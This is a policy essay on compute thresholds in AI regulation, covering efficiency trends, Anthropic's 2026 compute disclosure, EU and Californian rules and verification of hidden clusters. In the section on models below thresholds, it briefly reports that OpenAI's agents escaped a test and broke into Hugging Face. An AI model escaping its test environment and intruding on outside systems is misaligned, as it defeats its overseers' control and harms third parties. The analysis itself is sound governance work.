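Chinchilla used slightly more compute than Gopher but answered 67.5 per cent of the questions on a broad exam benchmark correctly, compared with Gopher's 60 per cent. DeepMind had made Gopher too large for the amount of text it was trained on. Compute alone therefore did not determine capability, but once developers knew how to divide it between a larger model and more text, total compute predicted loss fairly well. With the best division, the fitted constants imply that ten times the compute cuts the loss penalties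 for limited model size and limited text by about 30 per cent each.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) used benchmark results to place 179 models on a single capability scale, with the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. Each tenfold increase in training compute added roughly the same amount of capability on that scale.

Compute therefore looked like a good proxy for capability when officials wrote the first AI laws. In a 2025 article with writers from Google DeepMind, Epoch AI notes that pretraining made up 90 to 99 per cent of training compute when the European Union drafted its AI Act. More compute generally meant a larger model, more training text and stronger abilities. Compute also suited regulators because developers roughly fix the amount before training starts and auditors can check it afterwards.

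Sara Hooker, who then led the research lab of the AI company Cohere, was an early critic of compute thresholds. In *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), she argued that the relationship between compute and risk was highly uncertain and changing quickly, so fixed thresholds would probably fail to reduce risk. She noted, for example, that Meta's Llama 3 8B outperformed Falcon 180B, which had 22 times as many parameters and had come out only seven months earlier.

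The two models differed less in compute than in size, because Meta trained its model on about 15 trillion tokens, compared with 3.5 trillion for Falcon. By the formula above, Meta's model took 7 × 10^23 operations and Falcon took 3.8 × 10^24, about five times as many. That still supports Hooker's point, though a single pair of models can't establish a rate, since Falcon may just have been inefficient for its time. Hooker also argued that techniques applied after pretraining could add a lot of ability for very little training compute. That argument became the more important objection after OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, two months later.

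### Algorithmic efficiency

To estimate how fast training methods improve, Ho and colleagues assume that

capability = *k* × ln(training compute) + *b*

where *k* is the benefit of extra compute and *b* is the quality of the methods. The difficulty is that both compute and methods have improved every year, so a better model doesn't show which of them deserves the credit.

Ho and colleagues estimated *k* from families of models that one developer trained in the same way at different sizes. Within such a family *b* stays the same, so any difference in capability should come from compute. They had enough data for three families, all from Meta, and the average *k* was 0.168. At that value, ten times the compute adds 0.39 units of capability, about the difference between GPT-4 and the Claude 3.5 Sonnet of October 2024. With *k* fixed, they could work out *b* for every model. Among frontier models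 it rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given capability fell each year by a factor of

e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168) ≈ 6

Because *k* is in the exponent, a small change in it makes a large difference:

| Family used to estimate *k* | *k* | Yearly efficiency gain | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.18 | 5 times | 2–10 |
| Llama 2 | 0.20 | 4 times | 1–10 |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.12 | 20 times | 7–50 |

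Ho and colleagues are suspicious of the result for Llama 3.1 but found no strong reason to exclude it. Without it, their central estimate would be a fourfold or fivefold gain a year. When they followed the models with the best methods at each date, rather than the most capable models, the gain was about ninefold a year, with estimates from 3 to 40. Sixfold is a reasonable middle figure, but the data do little to rule out twofold or twentyfold.

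The most capable models improved by about 0.55 units a year, and better methods account for 0.3 units of that. By this estimate, more than half of the progress would have happened even if training runs had stopped growing.

### Reinforcement learning, distillation and synthetic data

Regulators could respond to more efficient pretraining by lowering their compute thresholds from time to time, which Epoch AI considers the easier part of the problem. The harder part is that a model's abilities now depend on several kinds of training, and nobody knows how many operations in one kind are equivalent to an operation in another.

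Reinforcement learning shows how large the differences can be. GPT-4o scored 48 per cent on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions, and o1 scored 77 per cent at its highest reasoning setting. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI probably built o1 from GPT-4o, with extra training that took less than 10 per cent as much compute as GPT-4o's pretraining. On Ho and colleagues' scale, o1 is 0.51 units ahead. At their average *k*, OpenAI would have needed about 21 times the compute to get that improvement from a larger pretraining run. Some of the gain came from letting o1 think for longer before it answered, rather than from the extra training.

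In a better-documented case, the Chinese company DeepSeek used reinforcement learning to raise a model's score on a mathematics competition from 10 to 71 per cent. The reinforcement learning used about a fifth as much compute as pretraining.

The turn to reinforcement learning also shows in the long-run data. Epoch AI found that the best score on its capabilities index began to rise 90 per cent faster in April 2024, and METR's time horizons began to grow 40 per cent faster that October. Mowshowitz reads OpenAI's published losses as showing little improvement in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. He concludes that nearly all the company's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from post-training and reasoning, which a regulator who watched only pretraining would have missed.

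Compute might become a better guide to capability again if regulators also counted what is used for reinforcement learning. In 2025, reinforcement learning compute was growing tenfold every three to five months, while pretraining compute was growing four- to fivefold a year. Such growth can't last, because once reinforcement learning takes up most of a company's training compute, it can grow only as fast as the company's total supply. If each additional operation then brings a smaller gain, the most capable models should again be those trained with the most compute. Epoch AI warns that reinforcement learning could instead stay unusually productive at large scale, allowing a model far below a compute threshold to exceed the abilities that the threshold was meant to catch.

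#### Compute spent on other models

In distillation, a developer trains a small "student" model to imitate the detailed outputs of a larger "teacher". DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 per cent of its teacher's performance with 40 per cent fewer parameters and 3 per cent of the training compute. Meta distilled the smaller Llama 4 models from a much larger model, Behemoth.

A full count of the student's compute would include its own training, the teacher's training, and running the teacher to produce the outputs. Epoch AI says that current policies typically count only the student's training. If a developer uses 3 × 10^26 operations to train a teacher and 2 × 10^25 to train its student, the student appears to have needed a fifteenth as much compute as the teacher, although it could not exist without that teacher.

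This is partly reassuring for someone looking for secret projects. A group with a small hidden cluster can't match the student's low figure unless it also has a teacher. It would have to train one on a large cluster, steal one, or use a model someone else has made available. Downloadable models make the last option easy, but the group can then use only the teachers that developers have chosen to release.

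Synthetic data, text that one model generates to train another, raises the same problem. For Microsoft's phi-4, generating this text took about a quarter of the pretraining compute, and the model used to generate it, GPT-4o, was stronger than phi-4. Kimi K2's Chinese developer used models to create entire practice environments, with tools, tasks and marking schemes.

Reinforcement learning may also need reward models, which score the main model's attempts. A lab may have to generate millions of answers to train one. OpenAI's researchers partly credited their reward models and a "universal verifier" for a gold-medal result at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, but Epoch AI notes that regulatory compute counts leave such models out.

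### Compute at inference

After training, a developer or customer can get more out of a model by letting it work for longer. Reading or writing a token takes about two operations per active parameter, so 50 million tokens take a model with 100 billion active parameters about 10^19 operations. That is a ten-millionth of the compute in a training run of 10^26 operations. Yet in AISI's hacking tests, one model could complete tasks about six times as long when it was allowed 50 million tokens instead of 2.5 million. Someone who knew only the model's training compute could not have predicted this improvement.

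Tools have a similar effect. Epoch AI gives the example of Claude Code, which lets Anthropic's model use a programmer's files, databases and other software. This access makes the model a far better coding assistant without any further training.

Heavy use still requires many chips. A million tasks of 50 million tokens each would take 10^25 operations. That would take 10,000 H100s about a month at the speed assumed for training, and longer in practice because chips usually run less efficiently at inference. A small hidden cluster could therefore provide enough compute for a few difficult tasks, but not for large numbers of agents.

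### Anthropic's disclosure

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic cofounders Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish said publicly that outsiders had usually overestimated the compute behind the company's models. According to 机器之心, McCandlish said that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, each took fewer than 10^26 operations, and that many took far fewer. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) reports a later clarification that these counts included post-training.

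Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in capability to better algorithms. He considers pretraining loss a much better sign of a model's abilities than total training compute, though he opposes using loss as a limit. He also expects that a developer could stay at the frontier without any single run above 10^26 operations, even if it did not slow its research.

Kaplan's claim about algorithms goes further than the earlier evidence. Ho and colleagues estimate that better methods contributed a little over half of the growth in capability, with an uncertainty range of a fifth to nine-tenths. But their data end in 2025 and cover many companies. Anthropic may have improved its methods faster than others, or everyone may have sped up in 2026.

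Anthropic gave an upper limit for most of its models, without naming them or giving a figure for each. The limit also applies to models individually, so if some were distilled from a larger model, their own figures would understate what it took to create them.

#### How outsiders got it wrong

Vladimir Nesov, who publishes detailed estimates of training runs, revised his own in reply to backslashN. He had thought that Anthropic's Opus 4 models had about 650 billion active parameters and 120 training tokens for each. He now guesses 450 billion parameters and 60 tokens for each. The formula for training compute shows what this does to the total:

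- old guess: 6 × 650 billion × 78 trillion ≈ 3 × 10^26 FLOP
- new guess: 6 × 450 billion × 27 trillion ≈ 7 × 10^25 FLOP

Each change looks small, but together they cut the estimate by a factor of four, because a smaller model with a fixed number of tokens per parameter is also trained on less text. Nesov had inferred the model's size partly from Anthropic's profit margins, which depend on how efficiently its chips run models for customers, so an error about that efficiency carried over into the estimate of training compute.

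Nesov also had to guess which number format Anthropic used, and he now thinks it was 16-bit. Chips perform at least twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, so the same chips running for the same time can produce very different totals in FLOP. A rule that sets a limit in FLOP should specify the number format.

The mistake shows how little outsiders can infer about a particular training run from a company's prices and products. An auditor with access to the developer's logs would have known the model's size, the number of tokens and the format, and so could still have measured the compute.

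### Reactions to the disclosure

backslashN called the news "really bad" for most proposed international agreements that rely on verifying compute. One such proposal, Plan A, would make advances in training methods public, on the reasoning that inspectors would be watching every cluster large enough to exploit them. If a dangerous model needs less compute than the plan assumed, unmonitored clusters may soon be large enough, or may be already. Another commenter, 2001zhaozhao, added that secret projects would be easier than Plan A's designers expected, so a pause could not last as long. There are two reasons for this. Training takes less compute than people thought, and better methods seem easier to find. Under Plan A, a secret project would also receive everyone else's methods for free.

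Nesov replied that "most" leaves room for exceptions. Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, may well have used more than 10^26 operations, and Opus 5.5 probably did too. The important figure for an agreement is the compute at which the most dangerous abilities appear. Suppose Fable 5 took 3 × 10^26 operations and the methods discovered since are three times as efficient. A developer would still need about 10^26 operations to match Fable 5, and more to match Fable 5.2. Nesov also guesses that Anthropic's next large model, whose pretraining the company has postponed until January 2027, will take about 1.5 × 10^27 operations.

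His figures for the Fable models are guesses, but his reading fits Anthropic's wording. An Opus model could have advanced the frontier early in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 operations, and Fable could have overtaken it later with more. Anthropic could settle the question by publishing the total number of operations for Fable 5.2.

Even if Nesov is right, the reassurance would not last long. A threefold gain within a year is slower than the sixfold average, but another threefold gain would cut the compute needed for a model like Fable 5 to about 3 × 10^25 operations. A METR employee, whom Mowshowitz quotes under the pseudonym Tenobrus, had already argued in November that loss was a better basis for a slowdown than compute alone. Much of the acceleration in AI research, the employee argued, seemed to come from using compute more efficiently.

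### When a frontier run fits in a hidden cluster

Koopmanschap and Barten estimated that a satellite search becomes unreliable for sites below about 10,000 H100-equivalents. At the useful speed assumed throughout, a site of that size could perform, in 90 days,

10,000 chips × (4 × 10^14 FLOP/s) × 7.8 million seconds ≈ 3 × 10^25 FLOP

A cluster that satellites could miss would take about 290 days to complete a training run of 10^26 operations. But if a frontier Anthropic model took only 5 × 10^25 operations, the same cluster could repeat that run in about 145 days. Some frontier training may therefore already be possible on such a cluster.

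Efficiency gains let developers reach the same capability with fewer chips every year. If efficiency keeps improving sixfold a year, a result that takes 10^26 operations today will take 1.7 × 10^25 in a year and about 3 × 10^24 in two years. At that point, 1,000 chips could produce it in about 80 days. They would need roughly a megawatt, and their cooling equipment would look like that of a hotel or supermarket.

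Since the rate is so uncertain, the table gives the number of H100-equivalents that a developer would need to reach the same result in 90 days at several different rates:

| Yearly efficiency gain | Today | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32,000 | 32,000 | 32,000 | 32,000 |
| 3 times | 32,000 | 10,700 | 3,600 | 1,200 |
| 6 times | 32,000 | 5,400 | 890 | 150 |
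| 20 times | 32,000 | 1,600 | 80 | 4 |

The number of chips falls below 10,000 after about thirteen months at threefold annual gains, eight months at sixfold and five months at twentyfold. The large disagreement about the rate therefore matters less than it seems when designing an agreement, because unless progress nearly stops, within about a year a search for buildings will no longer be able to rule out a repeat of today's largest runs. The more extreme entries are less reliable, since there is no good reason to think that a steep trend will continue for three years or that four chips could hold and train such a model.

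The calculation also assumes that the secret developer has the best current methods. Leading companies keep many of these methods confidential, so a hidden group would have to steal them, wait for someone to publish them, or run more experiments to find its own. It would also need suitable data and reinforcement learning environments, and it would lose time to failed runs. These obstacles could delay it by a year or more. An agreement that made all research public would remove most of them.

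#### Gains that appear only at large scale

A small cluster may not get the full benefit of better methods. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) discusses innovations that help little in small training runs and much more in large ones. In Davidson's example, which uses invented numbers, a mixture of experts makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10^20 operations but 4 times as efficient at 10^25.

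Experiments provide evidence for this effect. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach and colleagues (2025) compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design, the LSTM, and found that the transformer's advantage grew with compute. They concluded that methods for small models had improved far more slowly than people assumed. The sixfold estimate does not account for the effect of scale, because Ho and colleagues lacked the data to test whether gains differ by scale and assumed that they don't.

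Suppose the yearly gain is sixfold for the largest runs but only threefold for runs the size of a hidden cluster's. After two years, the result that takes 10^26 operations today would still take the hidden cluster 1.1 × 10^25. A site with 1,000 chips would then need about 320 days instead of 80. Inspectors and whistleblowers would have four times as long to find it, but the site could still finish the run.

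Davidson thinks the correction is small for his question of whether AI could rapidly improve itself with a fixed supply of chips. He imagines a company that trains a model with 10^25 operations in 2025 and one with 3 × 10^25 in 2026. Its methods become about 3 times as efficient when measured at the new scale, and 2.5 times when measured at the old one. But these runs differ only threefold in size. A hidden cluster might be a hundred times smaller than a leading company's, and its disadvantage could be much larger.

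### Total compute and single runs

Kaplan still calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because developers need huge amounts for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. Their spending supports his view, since companies would be unlikely to pay for so much compute if good algorithms could replace chips. According to You, Anthropic's spending on compute is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold.

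That spending also shows how small a part of a company's work one training run can be. At $2 per H100-hour, a run of 10^26 operations costs about $140 million. The nearly $10 billion that You reports for Anthropic's third quarter of 2026 would cover about 70 such runs. Much of the money went on serving customers, but a tenth of the total would have paid for seven runs.

A rule that applies to one run at a time therefore misses most of the compute that goes into better models, including the experiments that produce efficiency gains. A limit on a company's total research compute would cover those experiments. It would also cover teachers, synthetic data and reward models, without anyone having to decide which finished model they belong to. Dean and Larsen propose a limit of this kind, and Westover and Sheffield wrote their definition of capabilities research for the same purpose. Anthropic's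 disclosure is much less of a problem for these plans than for thresholds on single runs. Anthropic has asked lawmakers since June 2026 to lower the usual threshold to 10^25, but it also chose the allocation of compute as one of its three public measures of the pace of AI development.

Epoch AI expects the most advanced abilities to keep appearing first among the developers that spend the most on compute. If so, counting compute remains a good way to find the companies that need close attention, even when it gives a poor estimate of what a particular model can do. Limiting these companies' research would also slow the discovery of new methods, so small groups would have to wait longer to copy them. But it could not withdraw methods that are already public, and a group using those would need only a fraction of the compute it took to discover them.

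## Compute as the trigger in law and capability as the test

A regulator has to decide which models to examine before knowing what they can do. Heim and Koessler (2024) defend a two-stage design in *Training Compute Thresholds*. First, a developer whose training run exceeds a set amount of compute must notify the regulator and test the model. The safety measures the developer must take then depend on the test results. The European Union and California both use compute for the first stage, but their thresholds differ by a factor of ten, and neither has a complete second stage.

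### Compute first, capability second

The main advantage of compute is that a developer can estimate it before training, by multiplying the planned size of the model by the planned amount of text, whereas nobody can test a model that doesn't exist yet. The calculation also costs almost nothing. Heim and Koessler add that compute is hard to game, because a developer who cuts it usually gets a weaker model, and that cloud companies can confirm it without seeing the developer's secrets. Compute also rises with cost, so small companies mostly fall below a threshold.

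Heim and Koessler accept that compute is a crude proxy for capability and an even cruder one for risk. They think it should not normally determine which safety measures a developer must take. It could justify precautions, such as protecting the model's weights from theft, if the developer may drop these precautions once they prove unnecessary. They also think most AI rules should not depend on training compute at all.

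This design withstands much of Sara Hooker's criticism of compute thresholds, because a filter can be inaccurate and still be useful. But missing a dangerous model is worse than flagging a harmless one. The developer of a harmless model above the threshold does some unnecessary testing, whereas a dangerous model below it may not be examined by anyone outside the company. That favours a low threshold, as long as the regulator has enough staff to deal with all the models above it.

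Heim and Koessler's proposal to count only pretraining compute is now out of date, because developers use far more compute for reinforcement learning than they used to, and the count would leave out much of a model's training. Heim and Koessler chose pretraining because scaling laws described it and because fine-tuning usually added only about 1 per cent to the compute (14 per cent in the largest ordinary case they knew of). They also pointed out that many companies fine-tune the same model, so someone would have to measure its compute each time, which is still a difficulty.

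### The rules in December 2026

| Rule | Compute threshold | Who has the fullest duties | In force |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | Every provider of a model above the threshold | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | 10^26 | Developers with annual revenue above $500 million | Since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | 10^26 | Developers with annual revenue above $500 million | From January 2027 |

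#### The European Union

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses "systemic risk", roughly a risk of serious harm across the Union. The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of knowing that the model will cross the threshold. The provider must also test the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure.

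A provider can contest the presumption by sending arguments with its notification. It must show that the model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. The duties apply unless the Commission accepts the argument. The presumption rests on the idea that such a model matches the most advanced ones, so the obvious evidence against it is poor test results. A provider who wants an exemption therefore has a reason not to try hard to bring out the model's best performance. The Commission should give less weight to low scores from the provider's own tests than to low scores from an independent tester.

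#### California and the other states

California's SB 53 applies to "frontier models" trained with more than 10^26 operations. The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* gives the full definition, which also counts operations used for fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other major changes the developer makes to an earlier model. A company becomes a "frontier developer" when it starts a training run that it intends to take past the threshold.

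Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model. Those with revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks, which the California State Assembly describes as risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The law does not prescribe the framework's substance. Compute therefore triggers disclosure in California, but the law does not require any particular safety measure in response to a test result.

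That may soon change. The recommendations in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) would have the state set minimum standards and require independent testing during training, development and deployment. The state could also order an emergency shutdown and limit the use of AI to design its own successors. Newsom leaves office in January, but his elected successor, Xavier Becerra, has said he will work with the legislature to carry out the recommendations.

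New York amended its RAISE Act to bring it close to California's law, and Illinois has also passed a law on frontier AI. According to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), all three laws concentrate on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports.

Congress has passed no equivalent, and President Biden's 2023 order, with its threshold of 10^26, is no longer in force. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *Policy can still work on short timelines*, describe two new proposals, the SAFE AI Act and a revised FRONTIER Act, which would set a federal minimum for AI rules. They thought the prospects for federal legislation within a few months were poor, though not hopeless. If a federal definition were adopted, California's Department of Technology would have to follow it in its recommendations where it suits the purposes of SB 53.

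### Calculating a model's compute

The European Commission published guidelines in July 2025 that explain how providers can estimate training compute. One method starts from the hardware:

compute = number of chips × time × peak speed per chip × average utilisation

Utilisation is the share of their peak speed that the chips achieve. The earlier estimate of 32,000 H100s for a 90-day run of 10^26 FLOP uses the same method, with utilisation of about 40 per cent.

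The other method counts the operations that the model's design requires. For an ordinary language model, the formula is 6 × *N* × *D*. Vladimir Nesov used it for his revised guess of 7 × 10^25 operations for Anthropic's Opus 4 models, which is seven times the European threshold but below the Californian one.

An outsider can check the first method more easily, because a cloud company's invoice shows how many chips were used and for how long. Checking the second requires knowing the model's size and the amount of training text, which developers often keep secret.

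Providers may choose how to estimate compute, but the estimate should be accurate to within 30 per cent. If a provider reports 8.5 × 10^24, the true figure could be as high as 1.1 × 10^25, which is above the threshold. This margin matters for a model near the threshold but hardly at all for the system as a whole, because the compute of the largest runs grows so quickly. It had been growing about fourfold a year when Heim and Koessler wrote, a rate at which it grows by 30 per cent in ten weeks.

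Which computation the provider includes in the total can matter more. Under the Act's introductory text, the total covers activities meant to improve the model before release, such as pretraining, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. Epoch AI notes that Biden's order did not count synthetic data, so the same model could have had a lower total under the order than under the Act.

#### Later changes to a model

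If the original provider continues to train a model, the guidelines treat the result as the same model and add the new compute to the total. If another company modifies the model, that company takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For a model trained with 6 × 10^25 FLOP, that means more than 2 × 10^25 FLOP. If the company doesn't know the original figure for a model with systemic risk, it can apply a threshold of a third of 10^25 FLOP instead.

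This rule spares thousands of businesses that make small adjustments, but it could miss large gains in capability. If an outside company had given a downloadable model the kind of extra training that probably turned GPT-4o into o1, the company would have stayed far below the rule's one-third threshold.

### Who checks the figure

The provider calculates its own compute in both systems. In the EU, the Commission's AI Office can demand documents, evaluate the model and impose fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A panel of independent scientists can also alert the office to a model it has overlooked. But the office does not routinely audit the compute of every large model, and it would have to suspect a false figure before asking for the records.

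California has even less independent checking. According to a California State Assembly analysis (2025), legislators responded to objections to the bill by removing a provision that would have required independent audits starting in 2030. Newsom has since signed two laws that could supply the auditors. SB 813 sets up a framework for independent organisations that assess AI models, and AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors with standards for their independence. Neither the EU AI Act nor SB 53 requires cloud companies to report their customers' large training runs, although their billing records would be the simplest way to discover undeclared runs.

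The law requires the Department of Technology to recommend, by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, whether to change the thresholds. The department must consider how simple they are, whether a developer can tell before training that the law will apply, and whether an outsider can verify this. Heim and Koessler attribute nearly the same advantages to compute. A capability score would do badly on at least two of these criteria, because nobody can measure it before training and outsiders need access to the model to verify it.

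### Models on the wrong side of the line

The clearest examples of capable models below the threshold are the Claude models that Anthropic, in its disclosure of 4 December, put under 10^26 operations. SB 53 does not require a transparency report for a model below that threshold, even if its developer has other models above it. Most of these Claude models could still be above 10^25 operations and so subject to the European rules.

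In a second, less clear case, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test in July 2026 and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The state said the incident did not meet SB 53's threshold for reporting (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Anthropic cofounder Sam McCandlish blames reliance on the 10^26 compute threshold (IT之家, 2026, *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*). But the law also requires developers to report mostly incidents that involve death, injury or catastrophic harm, so a lower compute threshold might have brought the model under the law without making the break-in reportable. OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California in August to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

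The opposite error grows more common as models age. Google's Gemini Ultra, the largest model of 2023, took an estimated 5 × 10^25 FLOP to train. A new model trained with the same compute and 2023's methods would still be above the European threshold, even though its abilities would no longer be close to the frontier. For this reason, Heim and Koessler do not assume that thresholds should only fall. Better algorithms are a reason to lower them, but regulators could raise them if experience shows that models of a certain size pose little risk, or if society gets better at defending itself.

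### Anthropic's case for 10^25

When Anthropic supported SB 53, it called the bill's 10^26 threshold a starting point. Since June 2026 it has recommended a threshold of 10^25 for large developers' models. According to IT之家, McCandlish gives three reasons. A threshold of 10^26 may miss capable models. Much of the recent improvement came from algorithms, so compute has tracked frontier capabilities less closely than people expected. And as AI does more of the research into algorithms, capabilities could improve faster without larger training runs. He also wants rules to consider what models can do and how much AI is speeding up research.

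Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors, though it cannot be sure without knowing their figures. If it is right, the change could bring more of its models than theirs into scope, so the proposal does not look designed to exempt Anthropic.

How long a lower threshold would help depends on the pace of efficiency gains. The Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* warns that a fixed threshold will miss equally powerful models as training improves, and uses an older estimate that efficiency doubles every 16 months. The following table shows how long it would take for a capability that now needs 10^26 operations to need only 10^25:

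| Efficiency gain | Time until a tenth of the compute is enough |
|---|---|
| Doubling every 16 months | 53 months |
| 3 times a year | 25 months |
| 6 times a year | 15 months |
| 20 times a year | 9 months |

At the sixfold rate, a threshold of 10^25 would be as outdated by early 2028 as 10^26 is now. California would then need another law, because legislators removed a provision that would have let the Attorney General adjust who the law covers, and the Department of Technology can only make recommendations. The European Commission can change its threshold without a new act of parliament.

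### How many models the thresholds catch

A lower threshold means more work for the regulator. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts how many released models will exceed each threshold. It projects that the world's compute for AI will grow about fourfold a year, assumes that 30 to 40 per cent of it will go into training released models, and divides that share among large and small models in the same proportions as in 2017–2023.

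| Threshold | April 2025 | End of 2028, median | End of 2028, 90 per cent range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | about 30 | 165 | 103–306 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 2 | 81 | 45–148 |

The number of models the EU regulates could be smaller because some models are available only in China, video generators may not count as general-purpose AI, and companies might avoid releasing models in Europe. It could also be larger because companies that modify a model can become providers. Kumar and Manning's data cover only notable models, so their median is probably too low.

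Comparisons between later counts and the forecast are uncertain because most developers keep their training compute secret and outsiders have to estimate it. Nesov's revision took the Opus 4 models out of the count above 10^26, California's threshold, but left them in the count above 10^25, the European one. If other estimates are too high by a similar factor, the count at California's threshold could be badly wrong while the European count changes much less. Anthropic's disclosure also suggests that the forecast of 81 models above 10^26 may be too high, at least if other companies have become similarly efficient.

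Kumar and Manning also considered a relative threshold, which would cover every model trained with at least a tenth of the compute of the largest run so far. This would cover a median of 14 to 16 new models a year, a steady workload for a regulator. But the threshold would rise as the largest run grew, even as dangerous abilities came to need less compute. If Anthropic's next large model takes 1.5 × 10^27 operations, as Nesov guesses, the threshold would rise to 1.5 × 10^26 and exclude most of the Claude models of 2026.

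### Other triggers

#### Revenue and spending

Lawmakers can also use company size to decide which developers a law covers. SB 53 combines compute with revenue, and legislators raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million while considering the bill. Revenue is easy to find in audited accounts, but a well-funded laboratory with no products could train a very capable model and still avoid the most extensive duties.

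A new Californian bill, introduced on 8 December, would instead apply to developers that spent more than $1 billion on frontier AI research and development in the past 12 months and had trained at least one model with more than 10^25 FLOP (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026, *Analyzing SB 27*). From April 2027 these companies could use only a set share of their compute for such research, and would have to wait for a set period before using a new model to automate that research. Lifland and colleagues support the bill and advised one of its sponsors on it.

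The bill's spending threshold largely determines which companies it covers. At $2 per H100-hour, $1 billion would pay for about 70 training runs of 10^25 operations, so few companies with that budget would fail the compute condition. The bill would cover a developer that spreads its money over many small experiments, which a threshold for single runs would miss. A small company could still distil a dangerous model from a larger one for a few million dollars without being covered. An auditor would also have to decide which spending on salaries and chips counts as frontier research, which isn't necessary when simply counting operations.

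#### Capability and effective compute

A law could instead apply to any model that tests show has dangerous capabilities. This would target what legislators care about, but someone would first have to decide which models to test. Requiring every developer to test every model would burden far more companies than a compute threshold does, and if testing were voluntary, careless developers would skip it. Heim and Koessler therefore prefer to use capability tests in the second stage, though they suggest combining them with compute in the first stage if scaling laws stop holding.

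A legal threshold could also be set in "effective compute", which adjusts a model's training compute for the efficiency of its training methods. If a run of 2 × 10^25 operations used methods five times as efficient as those of a chosen base year, it would count as 10^26. This would stop the threshold from going out of date as methods improve, but someone would have to measure the efficiency of each developer's secret methods. Published estimates of the average yearly gain in efficiency range from about twofold to twentyfold, so two honest auditors could put the same model on different sides of the threshold.

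#### Designation by the regulator

The EU AI Act also lets the Commission designate a model as posing systemic risk even if it used less than 10^25 FLOP. The Commission can consider the model's size, training data, test results and number of users. This is probably the best remedy for an unexpectedly capable small model, because the Commission doesn't have to change the rule for everyone else. But the Commission has to find out about the model first, often only after release. A company also can't know in advance whether its model will be designated, whereas it can calculate its compute before training.

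These methods work better together. Compute or spending can automatically identify the companies that must report, and the regulator can add the exceptions by hand. Epoch AI suggests regulating whole organisations, or the riskiest uses, so that less depends on how anyone counts the operations behind a particular model.

### Surveillance and concentrated power

Sastry and colleagues, who favour compute governance, accept that it could threaten privacy and concentrate power. A government that monitors people's computer use to find dangerous AI projects could also use the information against journalists or political opponents. Sastry and colleagues recommend excluding small-scale computing and computing unrelated to AI from compute governance.

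Present thresholds are far above ordinary computer use. One H100 would need almost 800 years to perform 10^25 operations at the speed assumed earlier, and renting enough chips would cost about $14 million. The laws also rely on developers to report on themselves, rather than on monitors placed on anyone's computer. The privacy objection becomes stronger if regulators keep lowering the threshold to account for better algorithms. A run of 10^23 operations costs about $140,000, which a university department could afford, and checking for undeclared runs of that size would mean watching many more customers.

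The other worry is that large companies will use the rules to keep out competitors. A company with billions in revenue can easily pay for a compliance department, while a start-up may not be able to. Hashim and colleagues quote a statement in which a group of Anthropic's critics accuse the company of having "lobbied for self-serving regulation".

How far this is true depends on the details of the rule. California's revenue condition spares start-ups from the most expensive duties, and Anthropic's proposed threshold of 10^25 would apply only to large developers. The European threshold has no revenue condition, so it will reach smaller companies as compute gets cheaper, unless the Commission raises it. SB 27 would even favour challengers, because its limits on research would apply only to companies that spend more than $1 billion. A company approaching that figure would have a strong reason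 to stay just below it.

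## Checking compute between rival states

The European Commission can demand a company's records and fine it for giving false ones, but nobody can do that to the United States or China. A government can also hide evidence in ways a company can't, such as by classifying a building, ordering a utility to change a bill, or keeping foreign inspectors out of a chip factory. Compute is easy to check largely because utilities, cloud companies and manufacturers keep separate records, but those records are no longer independent if the state being checked governs all of these businesses.

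### Chips and fissile material

Nuclear safeguards are the usual model for checks between states. AI chips resemble fissile material, the enriched uranium or plutonium that a bomb needs, in some ways but not others.

| | Fissile material | AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Scarcity | Ore is common, but enrichment plants and reactors are not | Silicon is common, but advanced chip factories are not |
| Producers | More than a dozen countries have enriched uranium | One company makes most advanced AI chips, with machines from one supplier |
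| Unit of account | Kilograms, with some measurement error | Individual chips with serial numbers |
| Signature | Radiation, and particles that stay on surfaces | Heat and electricity use, only while the chips run |
| Civilian use | Mostly in forms unsuitable for bombs | The same chips serve customers and train models |
| Dangerous quantity | Almost constant | Shrinks every year |

Chips are easier to account for than plutonium. The IAEA treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as a "significant quantity", roughly the amount at which it can't rule out a bomb. If a plant processes 8,000 kilograms a year and measures it with an error of 1 per cent, 80 kilograms could go missing without exceeding that error. Chips can be counted one by one, so an honest count has no measurement error.

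Nuclear inspectors have the advantage in the next two rows. They can wipe a surface and find particles of enriched uranium long after someone has removed the rest, whereas a chip leaves hardly any trace once it is removed. Most power reactors also run on uranium that is far too weakly enriched for a bomb. The nearest equivalent in AI would be chips with connections too slow for a large training run.

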